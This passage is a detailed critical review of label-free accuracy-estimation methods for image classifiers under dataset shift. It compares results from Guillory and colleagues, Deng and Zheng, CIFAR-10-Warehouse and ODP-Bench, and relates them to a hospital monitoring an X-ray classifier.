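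| Rotation prediction | 9.4 | 11.5 |
| Discriminator A-proxy | 5.2 | 33.5 |

(For AC on natural shifts, the paper's text has 9.2 points where its table has 8.7. The order of the methods is the same with either figure.)

On the held-out corruptions, the Fréchet distance's average error is a tenth of a point lower than DoC's, but the spread around each average is more than ten times that difference, so these results give no grounds for preferring either. On natural shifts, the Fréchet distance's error is more than twice DoC's. Guillory and colleagues also conclude that a study of corruptions alone might never have revealed DoC's advantage.

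Accuracy fell by an average of 23 points on the natural shifts and 33 on Syn2, so greater severity doesn't explain why the predictors did worse on the natural shifts. Compared with assuming that accuracy stays the same, the Fréchet distance removes 88 per cent of the error on Syn2 but only about half of it on the natural shifts. On the natural shifts, the discriminator A-proxy does worse than that assumption. AC, which needs no fitting, beats every method in the table except the versions of DoC.

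Fitting on corruptions did help DoC. Suppose that fog lowers a classifier's confidence by 10 points and its accuracy by 15, and that noise lowers them by 20 and 30. The fitted line will turn a 12-point fall in confidence on a new dataset into an 18-point fall in accuracy, where direct subtraction would predict 12. The confidence-based estimates in the study were too optimistic for nearly all the natural shifts, so a correction in this direction was needed, and it cut the error from 7.2 points to 5.0. What the corruptions taught about confidence carried over to natural shifts fairly well. (DoC's standing in later comparisons is less secure: Yu and colleagues plot it among the proxies whose rank correlations are lower on natural shifts than on corruptions.)

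The gain depends on the corruptions used for fitting. With lines fitted on Syn2 instead, DoC's error on the natural shifts is 6.6 points, only slightly better than direct subtraction. The error is 12.6 points for the Fréchet distance and 26.1 for the discriminator A-proxy, so the overall pattern is the same.

### Why the distances failed to carry over

Guillory and colleagues offer two possible explanations. The distances may mostly contain information about corruptions, or they may also contain information about natural shifts that is related to accuracy in a way a predictor can't learn from corruptions.

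For the discriminator, the second explanation looks right. Across all the natural shifts and classifiers together, the discriminator scores correlated with the accuracy gap more strongly than any other measure except the confidence measures. A line fitted to those points would have predicted the gap reasonably well, but the line fitted to corruptions did not match them. A high correlation on natural shifts therefore doesn't show that a predictor fitted on corruptions will work there.

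The case is less clear for the Fréchet distance and MMD. Their correlations are poor when all classifiers are pooled but much better for a single network, and each classifier had its own fitted line. A curved relation doesn't seem to be the problem either, since the team found the same pattern on natural shifts after replacing the line with a small neural network.

The obvious way to decide would be to fit on some natural shifts and test on others. Apart from the test on ImageNet-A, the study has no such experiment, and with six datasets, three of them nearly alike, it could hardly have had one. It does have the reverse of the main experiment, with lines fitted on the natural shifts and tested on corruptions:

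| Estimate | Syn1 | Syn2 |
|---|---|---|
| AC, no fitting | 9.2 | 7.5 |
| Direct DoC subtraction, no fitting | 5.8 | 4.3 |
| DoC fitted on natural shifts | 7.0 | 9.6 |
| Fréchet distance fitted on natural shifts | 5.6 | 4.5 |

Here the Fréchet distance does best, and on Syn2 the fitted DoC has more than twice the error of plain subtraction. Accuracy probably falls further for each point of lost confidence under natural shifts than under corruptions, so a line fitted on natural shifts predicts too large a loss on corruptions. If so, no single line relates DoC to accuracy loss under every kind of shift, and DoC did well in the main experiment because a line slightly too shallow for natural shifts still predicts better than no fitted line.

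### Blurs, AugMix and ImageNet-A

DoC with regression also fails on some corruptions. It was less accurate than AC on defocus blur and Gaussian blur, two of the eight types in Syn2. Syn1 contains no blurs, so the regression was fitted without any, but this can't fully explain the failures because DoC was more accurate than AC on motion, glass and zoom blur. The team don't settle on an explanation.

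A second weakness depends on how the classifier was trained. DoC's advantage over AC on natural shifts shrank sharply for the networks trained with AugMix, and it vanished for the one trained with both AugMix and DeepAugment. These networks were trained on distorted images, so corruptions reduce their accuracy less. The network trained with both methods lost about 20 points of accuracy on corruptions and 20 on natural shifts, whereas a standard ResNet-50 lost 37 and 25. A line fitted on corruptions describes how such a network behaves on the kind of distortion it was trained to handle, but the hospital's X-rays will differ in ways that training did not cover. Before relying on a line fitted to noise and blur, a hospital would want to know whether the developer had used them in training.

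The errors behind the 5.0-point average also varied widely between the natural datasets. On the video frames and the easiest version of ImageNet-V2, AC alone was already within 5 points of the true accuracy. ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-Rendition were much harder. DoC roughly halved the error on them, but the remaining error was still larger than AC's on any dataset of ordinary photographs. Including more sketches would have made every average in the natural column worse.

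Every method made large errors on ImageNet-A. Its photographs are real and unaltered, but its creators selected them using a classifier's mistakes, and the twelve classifiers lost 87 points on them. AC was wrong by 47.6 points on average. DoC was wrong by 38.8 points when fitted on Syn1 and by 29.2 when fitted on the natural shifts. The discriminator A-proxy fitted on Syn1 was wrong by 110.9 points, so its line must have predicted accuracies below zero or above 100 per cent. A hospital's X-rays will not have been selected to fool its classifier, so the ImageNet-A results are better read as a limit than as a forecast. The two DoC results are still informative, because fitting on only six natural datasets gave a smaller error than fitting on 11 types of corruption.

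### Regressions fitted on transformed images

A year earlier, Deng and Zheng (2020) had used much the same strategy in *Are Labels Always Necessary for Classifier Accuracy Evaluation?* and reported useful estimates. They fitted regressions on artificial datasets and tested them on real ones, first for digits and then for photographs.

They trained a small network on MNIST's handwritten digits. To make each dataset, they cut out the MNIST test digits, pasted them onto a patch of a random photograph, and applied three of six transformations (contrast, rotation, colour, brightness, sharpness and translation). They made 3,000 datasets this way, using 2,000 for fitting and the other 1,000 for validation. The photograph classifier was a ResNet-50 trained on COCO images with twelve classes, such as bird, bus and dog. They pasted the COCO objects onto new backgrounds to make 1,600 datasets, and used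 1,000 of them for fitting.

The study compared two regressions. The first predicts accuracy as a linear function of the Fréchet distance. The second is a neural network that also receives the average feature vector and a compressed form of the covariance matrix, which give it some information about the direction of a dataset's shift as well as its size. The baseline was the share of images on which the classifier's confidence exceeded a fixed threshold. The table gives the accuracies in per cent.

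| | SVHN (digits) | USPS (digits) | Pascal | Caltech | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 25.5 | 64.1 | 86.1 | 93.4 | 88.8 |
| Line from Fréchet distance | 26.3 | 50.1 | 83.9 | 79.8 | 83.2 |
| Neural network | 27.5 | 64.1 | 87.8 | 89.4 | 91.8 |
| Share with confidence above 0.7 | 10.1 | 43.6 | 88.3 | 93.3 | 90.2 |

The neural network's digit estimates are impressive. True accuracy is near 25 per cent on one dataset and near 64 on the other, and both estimates are within about two points. The photographs are a much weaker test. The network's root mean squared error (like MAE, but with more weight on large misses) is 3.0 points on them, but the three true accuracies are so close together that a constant guess of 89.5 per cent would have the same error. Nobody could have known in advance that 89.5 was the right constant, but three datasets within eight points of each other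 can't show whether a predictor tracks changes in accuracy. The network also wrongly put ImageNet above Caltech.

The line fitted to the Fréchet distance did worse, ranking the three photograph datasets in exactly the reverse order of accuracy. On the artificial datasets, the rank correlation between the distance and accuracy had been about −0.91, close to a perfect −1. Deng and Zheng attribute the error on Caltech to its plain backgrounds, which make the objects easy to classify but also make the images very unlike the crowded scenes of COCO. Because the distance is large, the line predicts low accuracy for Caltech, although its accuracy is the highest of the three. The same error could occur in a hospital if a new machine produced sharper X-rays, which would be further from the training data but might make the classifier more accurate.

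Simple confidence with a threshold of 0.7 had an error of 1.5 points on the photographs, lower than either regression, and ranked those test sets correctly. On the digits, however, its error was 18 points, and raising the threshold to 0.9 increased its error on the photographs to 7 points. Deng and Zheng object that one can't choose the threshold without target labels. ATC later addressed this problem by using source data to set the threshold.

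Deng and Zheng also edited the three photograph datasets with transformations absent from the fitting data, such as shearing and blanking out a patch. They write that the neural network had lower errors than the line on all nine datasets, including the originals, but their chart shows lower errors for the line on two of the edited ones. The network's largest error across the nine was 5.8 points, compared with 13.6 for the line.

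*What Does Rotation Prediction Tell Us about Classifier Accuracy* (Deng, Gould and Zheng, 2021), a follow-up that replaced distance with rotation prediction, is open to the same doubt about narrow tests. Deng, Gould and Zheng trained networks to classify images and predict their rotation, using shared layers for both tasks. Across 500 altered versions of the CIFAR-10 test set, 75 of them from CIFAR-10-C, accuracy on the two tasks had a correlation of 0.977. A line fitted on such sets then gave an estimate of 91.9 per cent for accuracy on CIFAR-10.1, a newly collected test set. The true accuracy was 88.2 per cent and the source accuracy was 94.8 per cent, so the line predicted less than half of the fall. On Pascal, Caltech and ImageNet, the root mean squared error was 2.7 points, and guessing the average accuracy every time would again have done as well.

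Guillory and colleagues found that rotation prediction worked poorly even on held-out corruptions, but they tested a different version from Deng and colleagues. They left the classifier's layers unchanged and trained only a linear rotation predictor on top, whereas Deng and colleagues trained the shared layers on both classification and rotation prediction. A hospital that buys a finished classifier can use only the version that Guillory and colleagues tested.

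### How far the two studies disagree

Both studies tested only one predictor in the same form, a linear fit that predicts accuracy from the Fréchet distance, and they agree on it. Converted to mean absolute error, Deng and Zheng's results for this fit are 7.2 points on the photographs and 7.4 on the digits, compared with 11.3 for Guillory and colleagues on their natural shifts. Deng and Zheng's more favourable conclusion rests on their neural network, which received more information than the distance alone. Guillory and colleagues gave their neural network only the distance, so their negative result is not evidence against Deng and Zheng's network.

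The fitting data also differed in including new backgrounds, which change what is in the picture, unlike noise and blur. A set of objects pasted onto plain sky may resemble Caltech quite closely, and Deng and Zheng suggest that the network learned from such sets to discount a large distance when the background is simple. They don't test this by leaving out the background step, which would also show whether better artificial shifts could close part of the gap. Their tests were also milder, with one classifier for each task and no sketches or artworks among the photographs.

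Deng and Zheng state that, for the method to succeed, the transformations in the fitting data must approximate the variation in the real cases. This is at least plausible for twelve everyday objects. But for a new hospital, someone would have to write programs that imitate other scanners, patients and labelling habits, and would need real data from other hospitals to check whether the imitations were good.

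The difficulty also arises with tabular data. *Performance Prediction Under Dataset Shift* (2022) fitted predictors on artificial perturbations of ten tabular datasets, and those built on shift-detection measures failed to generalise to unseen domains. Another type, which the paper calls error predictors, gave a consistent improvement.

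## CIFAR-10-Warehouse: 180 new test sets against 188 corrupted ones

Guillory and colleagues had only six natural datasets, and such small numbers are normal for natural shifts. PACS has four domains, DomainNet has six, and CIFAR-10.1 and CIFAR-10.2 are one test set each. With four target sets, an uninformative proxy has a one in six chance of reaching a rank correlation of at least 0.8. iWildCam has wildlife pictures from 323 cameras, but the species differ between cameras, so researchers usually merge the cameras into a few large sets.

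*CIFAR-10-Warehouse* (Sun, Leng and colleagues, 2023) assembles 180 test sets that all have CIFAR-10's ten classes. Running a CIFAR-10 classifier on every set gives 180 comparisons between a proxy and the true accuracy.

### Searches, prompts and cleaning

| Group | Sets | How the team obtained the pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword | 95 | searches for a class name with a colour filter, on Google, Bing, Baidu, 360, Sogou, Flickr and Pexels |
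| Cartoon | 48 | the same with the word "cartoon" added, on Google, Bing, Baidu and 360 |
| Generated | 37 | prompts to Stable Diffusion, an image generator: 12 sets of photographs by colour, 12 of cartoons by colour, and 13 of oddities such as origami animals or a ship painted on a T-shirt |

Each set therefore has one source and, with some exceptions, one colour, such as yellow pictures from Flickr. Filtering by colour also changes what the pictures show, because a search for yellow birds brings up different species and backgrounds. The team removed wrong pictures by hand, which left 608,691. Most sets have between 1,000 and 6,000 pictures, and the classes are moderately unbalanced.

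The comparison suite has 188 corrupted sets, all made from the photographs of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-10.1 and CIFAR-10.2. They include CIFAR-10-C and a second collection with other corruption types. (The dataset counts that the team lists add up to 188 only if each of Hendrycks and Dietterich's 19 corruption types counts once, with its severities pooled.)

### Most of the extra error comes from cartoons and generated pictures

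For each classifier and proxy, the team fitted a line predicting accuracy from the proxy on 179 of the new sets, estimated accuracy on the remaining set, and repeated this for all 180. The error is small if all the sets lie close to one line. The team fitted and tested each line within a single suite, so the results don't show how well a line fitted to corrupted sets would predict accuracy on the new sets, which was the question Guillory and colleagues asked.

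For a ResNet44, the MAE averaged over all methods was 3.62 points on the corrupted sets and 6.65 on the new ones. It was 5.26 on the keyword sets, 6.98 on the generated sets and 9.14 on the cartoons. The next table gives averages over 40 classifiers.

| Proxy | Corrupted | Keyword | Generated | Cartoon | All 180 new sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share with confidence above 0.9 | 3.59 | 4.34 | 7.70 | 9.53 | 6.42 |
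| ATC | 3.74 | 4.57 | 7.74 | 9.88 | 6.64 |
| DoC | 3.81 | 4.63 | 7.86 | 10.10 | 6.75 |
| Nuclear norm | 3.58 | 4.82 | 5.00 | 7.15 | 5.48 |
| Fréchet distance | 6.04 | 6.24 | 7.43 | 9.48 | 7.35 |
| Bag of prototypes | 3.63 | 5.24 | 7.68 | 6.78 | 6.15 |
| Agreement over many sets | 3.32 | 2.72 | 7.17 | 5.78 | 4.45 |
| Average of all ten versions | 3.96 | 4.70 | 7.43 | 8.98 | 6.40 |

Bag of prototypes assigns each target picture to the nearest of a fixed set of typical feature vectors, then compares the counts with those for the source. The agreement method is the team's adaptation of the one by Baek and colleagues. It scores a classifier on each target set by its agreement with a pool of 70 classifiers, then fits the line across sets. This takes a lot of computation, with 2,415 pairs of classifiers to compare on every set, and a hospital is unlikely to have 70 pneumonia classifiers.

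The DoC row also covers AC, because a line fitted to either gives the same estimates for any one classifier. Six of the ten versions behind the average are confidence scores of some kind, including entropy and two more thresholds, so the average mostly reflects how confidence scores perform. With the ResNet44, the error of those six rose from 3.2 to 7.3 points, while the error of the other four rose from 4.2 to 5.6.

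The average error on the keyword sets, which come closest to a natural shift, is only 0.74 points higher than on corruptions. These sets make up more than half of the new suite but account for about a sixth of the gap in average error between the suites. The agreement method was more accurate on them than on corruptions. Comparing only the suite averages, 3.96 and 6.40, therefore exaggerates how much harder ordinary web pictures are for these proxies.

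The keyword sets also differ a good deal from one another. The average error was 3.32 points on the Google sets, below the figure for corruptions, and 6.81 on the Bing sets. Some evidence suggests that the Google sets are simply mild. *In Search of Lost Online Test-time Adaptation* (2023), a survey of methods that adjust a classifier while it works on target data, compares the Google sets with CIFAR-10-C. Unadjusted classifiers were more accurate on the Google sets, and their accuracy varied less from set to set. When accuracy varies little, even a poor proxy with a fitted line will have a small error.

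On Bing, the high error comes mainly from three proxies. The Fréchet distance was off by 13.0 points, and the nuclear norm and bag of prototypes by 10.9 each, while the share of images with confidence above 0.9 was off by only 4.7. Sun and colleagues don't explain this. All three can change with class proportions as well as with accuracy, so the class balance of the Bing sets would be a sensible first check.

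The Fréchet distance also did poorly on the plain generated photographs, with an error of 12.6 points. Sun and colleagues say that generated pictures tend to show large, distinct objects and are comparatively easy to classify, but they base this on networks that had generated pictures in their training data. If such pictures are also easy for the CIFAR-10 classifiers, this is the problem Deng and Zheng had with Caltech, where the pictures were far from the source but easy to classify.

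Sampling noise explains little of the gap. The new sets average about 3,400 images, while more than half of the corrupted ones have only 2,000. The smallest new sets are noisier. At 80 per cent accuracy, the standard error is 2.3 points for a set of 300 images. It falls to 1.3 points with 1,000 images, and few sets have fewer images than that.

The corrupted suite may be easy partly because its pictures are so close to the training data. Sun and colleagues also trained a classifier on CIFAR-10-F, whose pictures come from Flickr. The proxies' errors on the new suite were lower than when the classifier was trained on CIFAR-10, but still much higher than on the corrupted suite. The nuclear norm, Fréchet distance and bag of prototypes didn't follow this pattern.

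### Choosing a proxy from its results on corruptions

A developer with one classifier might test several proxies on corrupted sets and keep the best. The table shows how this would have turned out for three classifiers. Each cell gives the error on the corrupted suite, then the error on the new one.

| Classifier | Best proxy on the corrupted suite | Best proxy on the new suite | Kendall's correlation |
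|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet44 | Share above 0.9 (3.06, 6.80) | Agreement (3.80, 4.56) | 0.07 |
| RepVGG-A0 | Bag of prototypes (3.25, 4.66) | Agreement (3.86, 4.14) | 0.73 |
| ShuffleNetV2 | Bag of prototypes (2.90, 5.73) | Agreement (3.00, 4.53) | 0.64 |

Kendall's correlation is the share of proxy pairs ranked in the same order on both suites, minus the share ranked in opposite orders. For the ResNet44 it is near zero, so the ranking of proxies on the corrupted suite barely predicts their ranking on the new one. The agreement proxy, for example, ranked eighth of ten on the corrupted suite and first on the new one. This is partly because the proxies perform so similarly on the corrupted suite. The best four are within 0.08 points of each other, and all except the Fréchet distance are within a point.

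Corruptions do not always rank proxies badly. For a fourth classifier, VGG13, the Fréchet distance was best on both suites, even though it is the worst proxy on average. When errors are averaged over 40 classifiers, the two suites rank the ten versions almost identically, with only two neighbours (bag of prototypes and the share above 0.9) changing places. Corruptions were a good guide to which proxies work for CIFAR-10 classifiers on average, but a poor guide to which one suits a particular classifier, such as the single one the hospital chooses to monitor.

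The ranking over all 180 sets also depends on the mixture of sets. The nuclear norm ranks second overall but seventh on the keyword sets alone, behind most of the confidence scores. Sun and colleagues compared how the methods ranked on similar groups within the new suite. The rank correlation was 0.44 between the Google and Flickr sets and 0.31 between two kinds of generated pictures. Changing the search engine can apparently reorder the proxies about as much as changing from corruptions to new pictures.

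Errors also varied more between classifiers on the new suite. Averaged over 13 methods, they ranged across classifiers from about 2 to 6 points on the corrupted sets and from about 2 to 12 on the new ones. A proxy's average error over 40 networks is therefore a weak guide to its error on another network.

### Relatives of the test set in the fit

The team left out one set at a time, which makes the test easier than one on a new kind of picture. If the left-out set is red cartoons from Google, the other 179 still include Google's cartoons in eleven other colours. The team also ran the same cartoon searches on Bing, as examples in the supplement by Sun and colleagues show, and the two search engines may well return some of the same pictures.

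An invented case shows how much this can matter. Each cell gives average confidence, then accuracy, in per cent.

| | Set 1 | Set 2 | Set 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 85 / 80 | 90 / 85 | 95 / 90 |
| Cartoons | 70 / 45 | 75 / 50 | 80 / 55 |

The classifier is overconfident by 5 points on photographs and by 25 on cartoons. If we leave out only cartoon set 2 and fit a line to the other five sets, the two remaining cartoon sets pull the line down, and the estimate for cartoon set 2 is 53 per cent, an error of 3 points. If we leave out all three cartoon sets, the line through the photographs is accuracy equals confidence minus 5, which gives 70 per cent for cartoon set 2, an error of 20 points. A developer meeting cartoons for the first time would face the 20-point error.

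Mixed fitting data can also increase the error. If we leave out photograph set 2 instead, the five-set line misses it by 3 points, whereas a line through the other two photograph sets would have predicted it exactly. So the error on the keyword sets might have been lower with a line fitted only to keyword sets, while the error on cartoons would probably have been higher if the fit had included no cartoons.

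It is hard to say how large the effect is in the real data. A straight line has only two parameters, so it cannot memorise the sets related to each test set. When each Bing set was left out, for example, the other eleven were still in the fit, yet the nuclear norm's estimates were off by almost 11 points. A more flexible regression would have gained more from the related sets. Corrupted sets are even more closely related, since they reuse the same photographs. Leaving out one set at a time therefore probably understates the proxies' error more on corrupted sets than on the new ones, which could explain some of the gap between 3.62 and 6.65.

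Many of the 180 sets are related, which also reduces the value of having so many. They fall into 14 groups by source and style: seven of keyword pictures, four of cartoons and three of generated pictures. If the sets in a group behave alike, a correlation over all 180 reflects closer to 14 independent observations than 180, which is still far better than four. A test of how well a proxy works on an unfamiliar kind of shift would leave out a whole group, or all the cartoons at once.

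On the new suite, the best proxy's published rank correlation with accuracy was 0.92 for ResNet44, 0.95 for RepVGG-A0, 0.92 for ShuffleNetV2 and 0.94 for VGG13. These values are high for uncorrupted images. The rank correlation between Fréchet distance and accuracy was −0.93 on the corrupted suite and −0.81 on the new one. Rank correlations don't depend on a fitted line, so the difference suggests that the new sets really are harder for that proxy.

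### Thumbnails and clean labels

The testbed includes colour filters and cartoons, but nothing that resembles the change of scanner or patients at a new hospital, and no set differs from another mainly by year. The cleaning also removed a difficulty that would remain in practice. A search for "deer" might return a tractor with that name on it, which the team would have deleted, but a deployed classifier would have to assign it a class. Every set also contains all ten classes. When the team removed one or two at a time, the confidence scores held steady or improved, depending on the class, while the nuclear norm was sensitive to the removal.

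In the main experiment, Sun and colleagues shrank every picture to 32 by 32 pixels, the size of CIFAR-10 images. In an appendix, they repeated the test at 224 by 224 pixels with four classifiers trained on CINIC-10. The rank correlations between proxies and accuracy were generally higher than at 32 by 32, and the confidence scores tended to do better than feature-based proxies. VGG13 was a partial exception, with clearly lower correlations for many proxies on the 360 and Bing sets.

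Sun and colleagues suggest that larger pictures show more detail and make the classes easier to tell apart. They preferred the small size because it made prediction harder, and they consider the larger one too simple to represent real conditions. That is debatable, because a hospital would not shrink its X-rays this much, and larger pictures would be a more realistic test for it. The main experiment may therefore be too pessimistic about confidence. But the training data changed along with the picture size, so size alone may not explain the improvement. The appendix also doesn't show whether the gap between corrupted and new sets would narrow at 224 by 224, because it gives no results for corrupted pictures at that size.

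## ODP-Bench: ten proxies on 29 shifted datasets

The experiments on CIFAR-10-Warehouse are across-dataset tests, but a hospital choosing among five classifiers needs an across-model test. For ODP-Bench, Yu and colleagues ran such tests, collecting 1,444 trained models and 29 target datasets and scoring ten proxies on each dataset. They conclude that most proxies do well on corruptions and generally fail on natural shifts. Their results support this strongly for classifiers trained on CIFAR but only weakly for those trained on ImageNet.

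### The classifiers behind each correlation

The ten proxies are ATC, DoC, the nuclear norm, neighbourhood invariance, MaNo, the dispersion score, MDE, agreement, COT and COTT. Yu and colleagues left out proxies that require further model training, such as rotation prediction. For each dataset, they computed the rank correlation between a proxy's scores and the true accuracies of a pool of classifiers, and they call the proxy effective on that dataset if the correlation is above 0.7. Four of the datasets contain corrupted images and 25 contain natural shifts, including two text datasets.

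The pools differ a good deal:

| Target datasets | Pool for each ranking |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C and four natural variants of CIFAR-10 | 57 classifiers: 19 architectures, three copies of each |
| CIFAR-100-C | 108 classifiers: 36 architectures, three copies of each |
| ImageNet-C, TinyImageNet-C and six natural variants of ImageNet | 109 ready-made networks from the Torchvision library |
| PACS, Office-Home, NICO++ and similar collections | 30 classifiers for each choice of source and target |
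| Waterbirds, CelebA and CheXpert (subgroups) | 30 classifiers |

(The other six datasets, from a collection called WILDS, have pools drawn mostly from 30 architectures.)

In the last two rows, the 30 classifiers come from only two architectures, a ResNet-50 and a ViT-B/16 vision transformer. The team trained five copies of each architecture from each of three kinds of pretrained weights. If the copies behave alike, the correlation depends on how the proxy orders six kinds of classifier. A proxy with no information would then exceed 0.7 by chance in roughly one ranking in fifteen, and fall below −0.7 equally often. The ImageNet and CIFAR rankings are much more reliable.

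### Nine of the 29 datasets

The table gives rank correlations for six of the proxies, the average Yu and colleagues report for all ten, and the number of proxies with a correlation above 0.7. ObjectNet has photographs of objects from unusual viewpoints. NICO++ groups its pictures by setting, such as grass, rock, water or dim light.

| Dataset | ATC | Neighbourhood invariance | Agreement | COTT | COT | Nuclear norm | Average of ten | Above 0.7 |
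|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 0.951 | 0.818 | 0.991 | 0.990 | 0.980 | 0.934 | 0.746 | 9 |
| NICO++ | 0.970 | 0.929 | 0.932 | 0.965 | 0.844 | 0.797 | 0.705 | 9 |
| ObjectNet | 0.794 | 0.875 | 0.973 | 0.845 | 0.706 | 0.674 | 0.620 | 5 |
| ImageNet-C | 0.933 | 0.790 | 0.933 | 0.839 | 0.583 | 0.596 | 0.576 | 4 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.993 | 0.845 | 0.996 | 0.986 | 0.357 | 0.260 | 0.565 | 5 |
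| TinyImageNet-C | 0.617 | 0.530 | 0.740 | 0.839 | 0.583 | 0.553 | 0.473 | 2 |
| Waterbirds | 0.219 | −0.194 | 0.473 | −0.883 | −0.960 | 0.449 | 0.059 | 1 |
| CelebA | 0.392 | 0.027 | 0.162 | −0.825 | −0.922 | 0.498 | 0.042 | 0 |
| CheXpert | 0.052 | −0.786 | −0.530 | −0.853 | −0.786 | 0.327 | −0.248 | 1 |

The average of 0.746 on CIFAR-10-C is too low compared with the six correlations in its row because it includes MDE's correlation of −0.832. MDE's sign is apparently reversed. Averages in the rest of this section exclude MDE unless they are the printed ones.

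"Generally fail" is too strong for the better proxies. ATC and agreement each exceed 0.7 on 16 of the 25 natural datasets, COTT on 14, and neighbourhood invariance on 12 of the 23 that contain images (Yu and colleagues did not run it on text). The description fits MaNo and DoC better, which exceed 0.7 on only two and three natural datasets respectively. None of the ten works on every dataset, and Yu and colleagues note that the four best use quite different principles, so the results don't point to one promising line of research.

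### The same classifiers on corrupted and natural pictures

The cleanest way to compare corruptions with natural shifts is to use datasets that share a pool of classifiers. For the 57 CIFAR-10 classifiers, the nine proxies have an average correlation of 0.921 on CIFAR-10-C. On the natural variants, the averages are 0.624 (CIFAR-10.1), 0.619 (CIFAR-10.2), 0.544 (STL-10) and 0.488 (CINIC-10). Small test sets may explain part of the gap. With 2,000 pictures and accuracy near 90 per cent, the standard error of the measured accuracy is about 0.7 points, enough to change the ranking of similar classifiers. But CINIC-10 has 70,000 pictures and the lowest average of the five. Neighbourhood invariance is an exception, with higher correlations on STL-10 and CINIC-10 than on CIFAR-10-C.

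The 109 ImageNet classifiers give a different picture:

| Target | Kind of shift | Average of nine proxies |
|---|---|---|
| ObjectNet | unusual viewpoints | 0.763 |
| ImageNet-C | corruption | 0.696 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | style | 0.664 |
| ImageNet-V2 | repeat of the collection | 0.652 |
| ImageNet-Rendition | style | 0.569 |
| TinyImageNet-C | corruption | 0.564 |

Only the video frames and ImageNet-A rank below TinyImageNet-C. The best proxies often rank these classifiers more accurately on natural images than on corrupted ones. COTT's correlation is 0.986 on ImageNet-V2 and 0.987 on ImageNet-Sketch, but 0.839 on ImageNet-C. ATC also does better on both natural sets than on ImageNet-C.

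Counting the correlations above 0.7 gives the same result. On CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C, all 18 correlations for the nine proxies exceed that threshold. On ImageNet-C and TinyImageNet-C, only six of 18 (33 per cent) do, close to the 35 per cent on the natural datasets. The contrast that Yu and colleagues draw in their conclusion therefore comes almost entirely from the two CIFAR benchmarks.

The ImageNet tests may make corruptions look harder than they usually are, because Yu and colleagues ran ImageNet-C and TinyImageNet-C only at severity 5 to save computation. When they tested neighbourhood invariance at every severity, its correlation fell as severity rose on both benchmarks. If other proxies follow the same pattern, including milder corruptions would have raised the ImageNet-C average, perhaps above that of ObjectNet. The CIFAR benchmarks seem to have kept all five severities, since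 their listed size is 50,000 pictures for each corruption type, five times the size of the test set. Part of the difference between the CIFAR and ImageNet results may therefore come from testing ImageNet only at the highest severity.

TinyImageNet-C also tests the classifiers at a different resolution from the one they were trained on. Its images are 64 by 64 pixels, but the classifiers in the pool were trained on full-sized ImageNet images. The low correlations may be due as much to this change in resolution as to the corruption.

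Severity alone can't explain how well the proxies work on natural shifts. Yu and colleagues point out that ObjectNet and NICO++ are also strongly shifted, yet many proxies work on them. For NICO++, they suggest that a new background changes the picture without changing how the picture relates to its label. They cite earlier measurements that found less concept shift and more covariate shift in NICO++ than in similar collections. This explanation is plausible, but one dataset is weak support for it. Waterbirds also changes the background, and almost every proxy fails there. In its training pictures, waterbirds usually appear over water, so a classifier can learn to use the background as evidence for the label.

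Yu and colleagues' explanation of the effect of style is weaker. About half of the proxies are effective on PACS and Office-Home, which have four styles each, but only two are effective on DomainNet, which has six. They attribute the decline to more complex and diverse styles. However, DomainNet also has 345 classes, against 7 in PACS and 65 in Office-Home, so style is only one possible cause.

### Subgroups with a single class

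For each of the three subgroup datasets, the target is the subgroup on which earlier studies found that classifiers do worst. These are blond men in CelebA, waterbirds shown on land in Waterbirds, and women who are ill in CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays. Every picture in a target has the same correct label, so class proportions change far more than they would at a hospital during a bad winter.

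COT and COTT have strongly negative correlations on all three, and Yu and colleagues suggest this is because both methods assume that class proportions change little. An invented example shows how this assumption can reverse a ranking. Suppose 20 per cent of the labelled source faces are blond and two classifiers make every prediction with full confidence. On a target set of only blond men, classifier A predicts "blond" 30 per cent of the time and classifier B 70 per cent, so those are also their accuracies. COT assumes that the predictions should match the source proportions, and with full confidence its estimated error is the size of the mismatch. That is 10 per cent for A and 50 per cent for B, so COT ranks A higher even though B is more accurate.

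| | True accuracy | Mismatch with the source | COT's estimate of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 30% | 10 points | 90% |
| Classifier B | 70% | 50 points | 50% |

The more blond men a classifier recognises, the worse COT rates it, at least once it says "blond" more often than the source proportion.

A further experiment on PACS indicates that changed class proportions can't explain the failure of every proxy. ODP-Bench treats each of the seven PACS categories as a separate target, so every picture in a target again has the same label, but no strong spurious correlation ties the category to an irrelevant feature. The experiment uses five proxies that don't need a variety of classes: ATC, DoC, neighbourhood invariance, MaNo and agreement. Their average is between 0.637 and 0.786 for the seven categories, compared with 0.718 on the whole of PACS, so having only one class makes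 hardly any difference. The same five proxies average 0.294 on Waterbirds, 0.283 on CelebA and −0.498 on CheXpert.

Yu and colleagues conclude that spurious correlations play a key part in the subgroup failures. A CelebA classifier that uses a person's sex as a clue will call a blond man "not blond" with high confidence. The more it relies on that clue, the more confident and the more often wrong it may be, so a confidence-based proxy may overestimate its accuracy. The PACS experiment fits this explanation but does not prove it. PACS has seven classes, while the subgroup datasets have two, and the team did not pick its categories for being the hardest. The experiment also leaves out COT and COTT, for which a single-class target is a problem by itself.

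The CheXpert result is the most relevant to the hospital. Six of the ten proxies correlate negatively with accuracy there, so a hospital that bought the classifier with the best COTT score would tend to get one that misses more illness in women. But the test measures only how often classifiers detect illness, so a classifier that called every patient ill would be 100 per cent accurate, and no hospital would want it. A real batch of X-rays would also include men and healthy women.

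The correlations are also rather uncertain. Each is computed from six kinds of classifier, and CelebA's target has only 180 pictures, so the standard error of the true accuracy can be as high as 3.7 points. Correlations of −0.8 or lower for COT and COTT are hard to dismiss when they recur on nearly all three datasets, but the gap between 0.16 for agreement and 0.50 for the nuclear norm on CelebA means little.

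### MDE's sign and DoC's missing term

MDE has a negative correlation with accuracy on 23 of the 29 datasets. A useless proxy's correlations would scatter around zero, so −0.832 on CIFAR-10-C means that MDE ranks classifiers rather well, but in reverse order. Peng and colleagues report positive correlations, near 0.99, on corrupted images. Their formula can give only positive values, yet the scores that Yu and colleagues plot for the art pictures of PACS seem to be negative, at about −2.15. The most likely explanation is that the benchmark reverses MDE's sign, perhaps because average energy rises as accuracy falls.

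The reversal matters most where the proxies do well. Without MDE, the average on CIFAR-10-C is 0.921 instead of 0.746, and with MDE's sign corrected it is 0.912. Averaged over all datasets of each kind, the result changes as follows:

| | Four corruption datasets | 25 natural datasets | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
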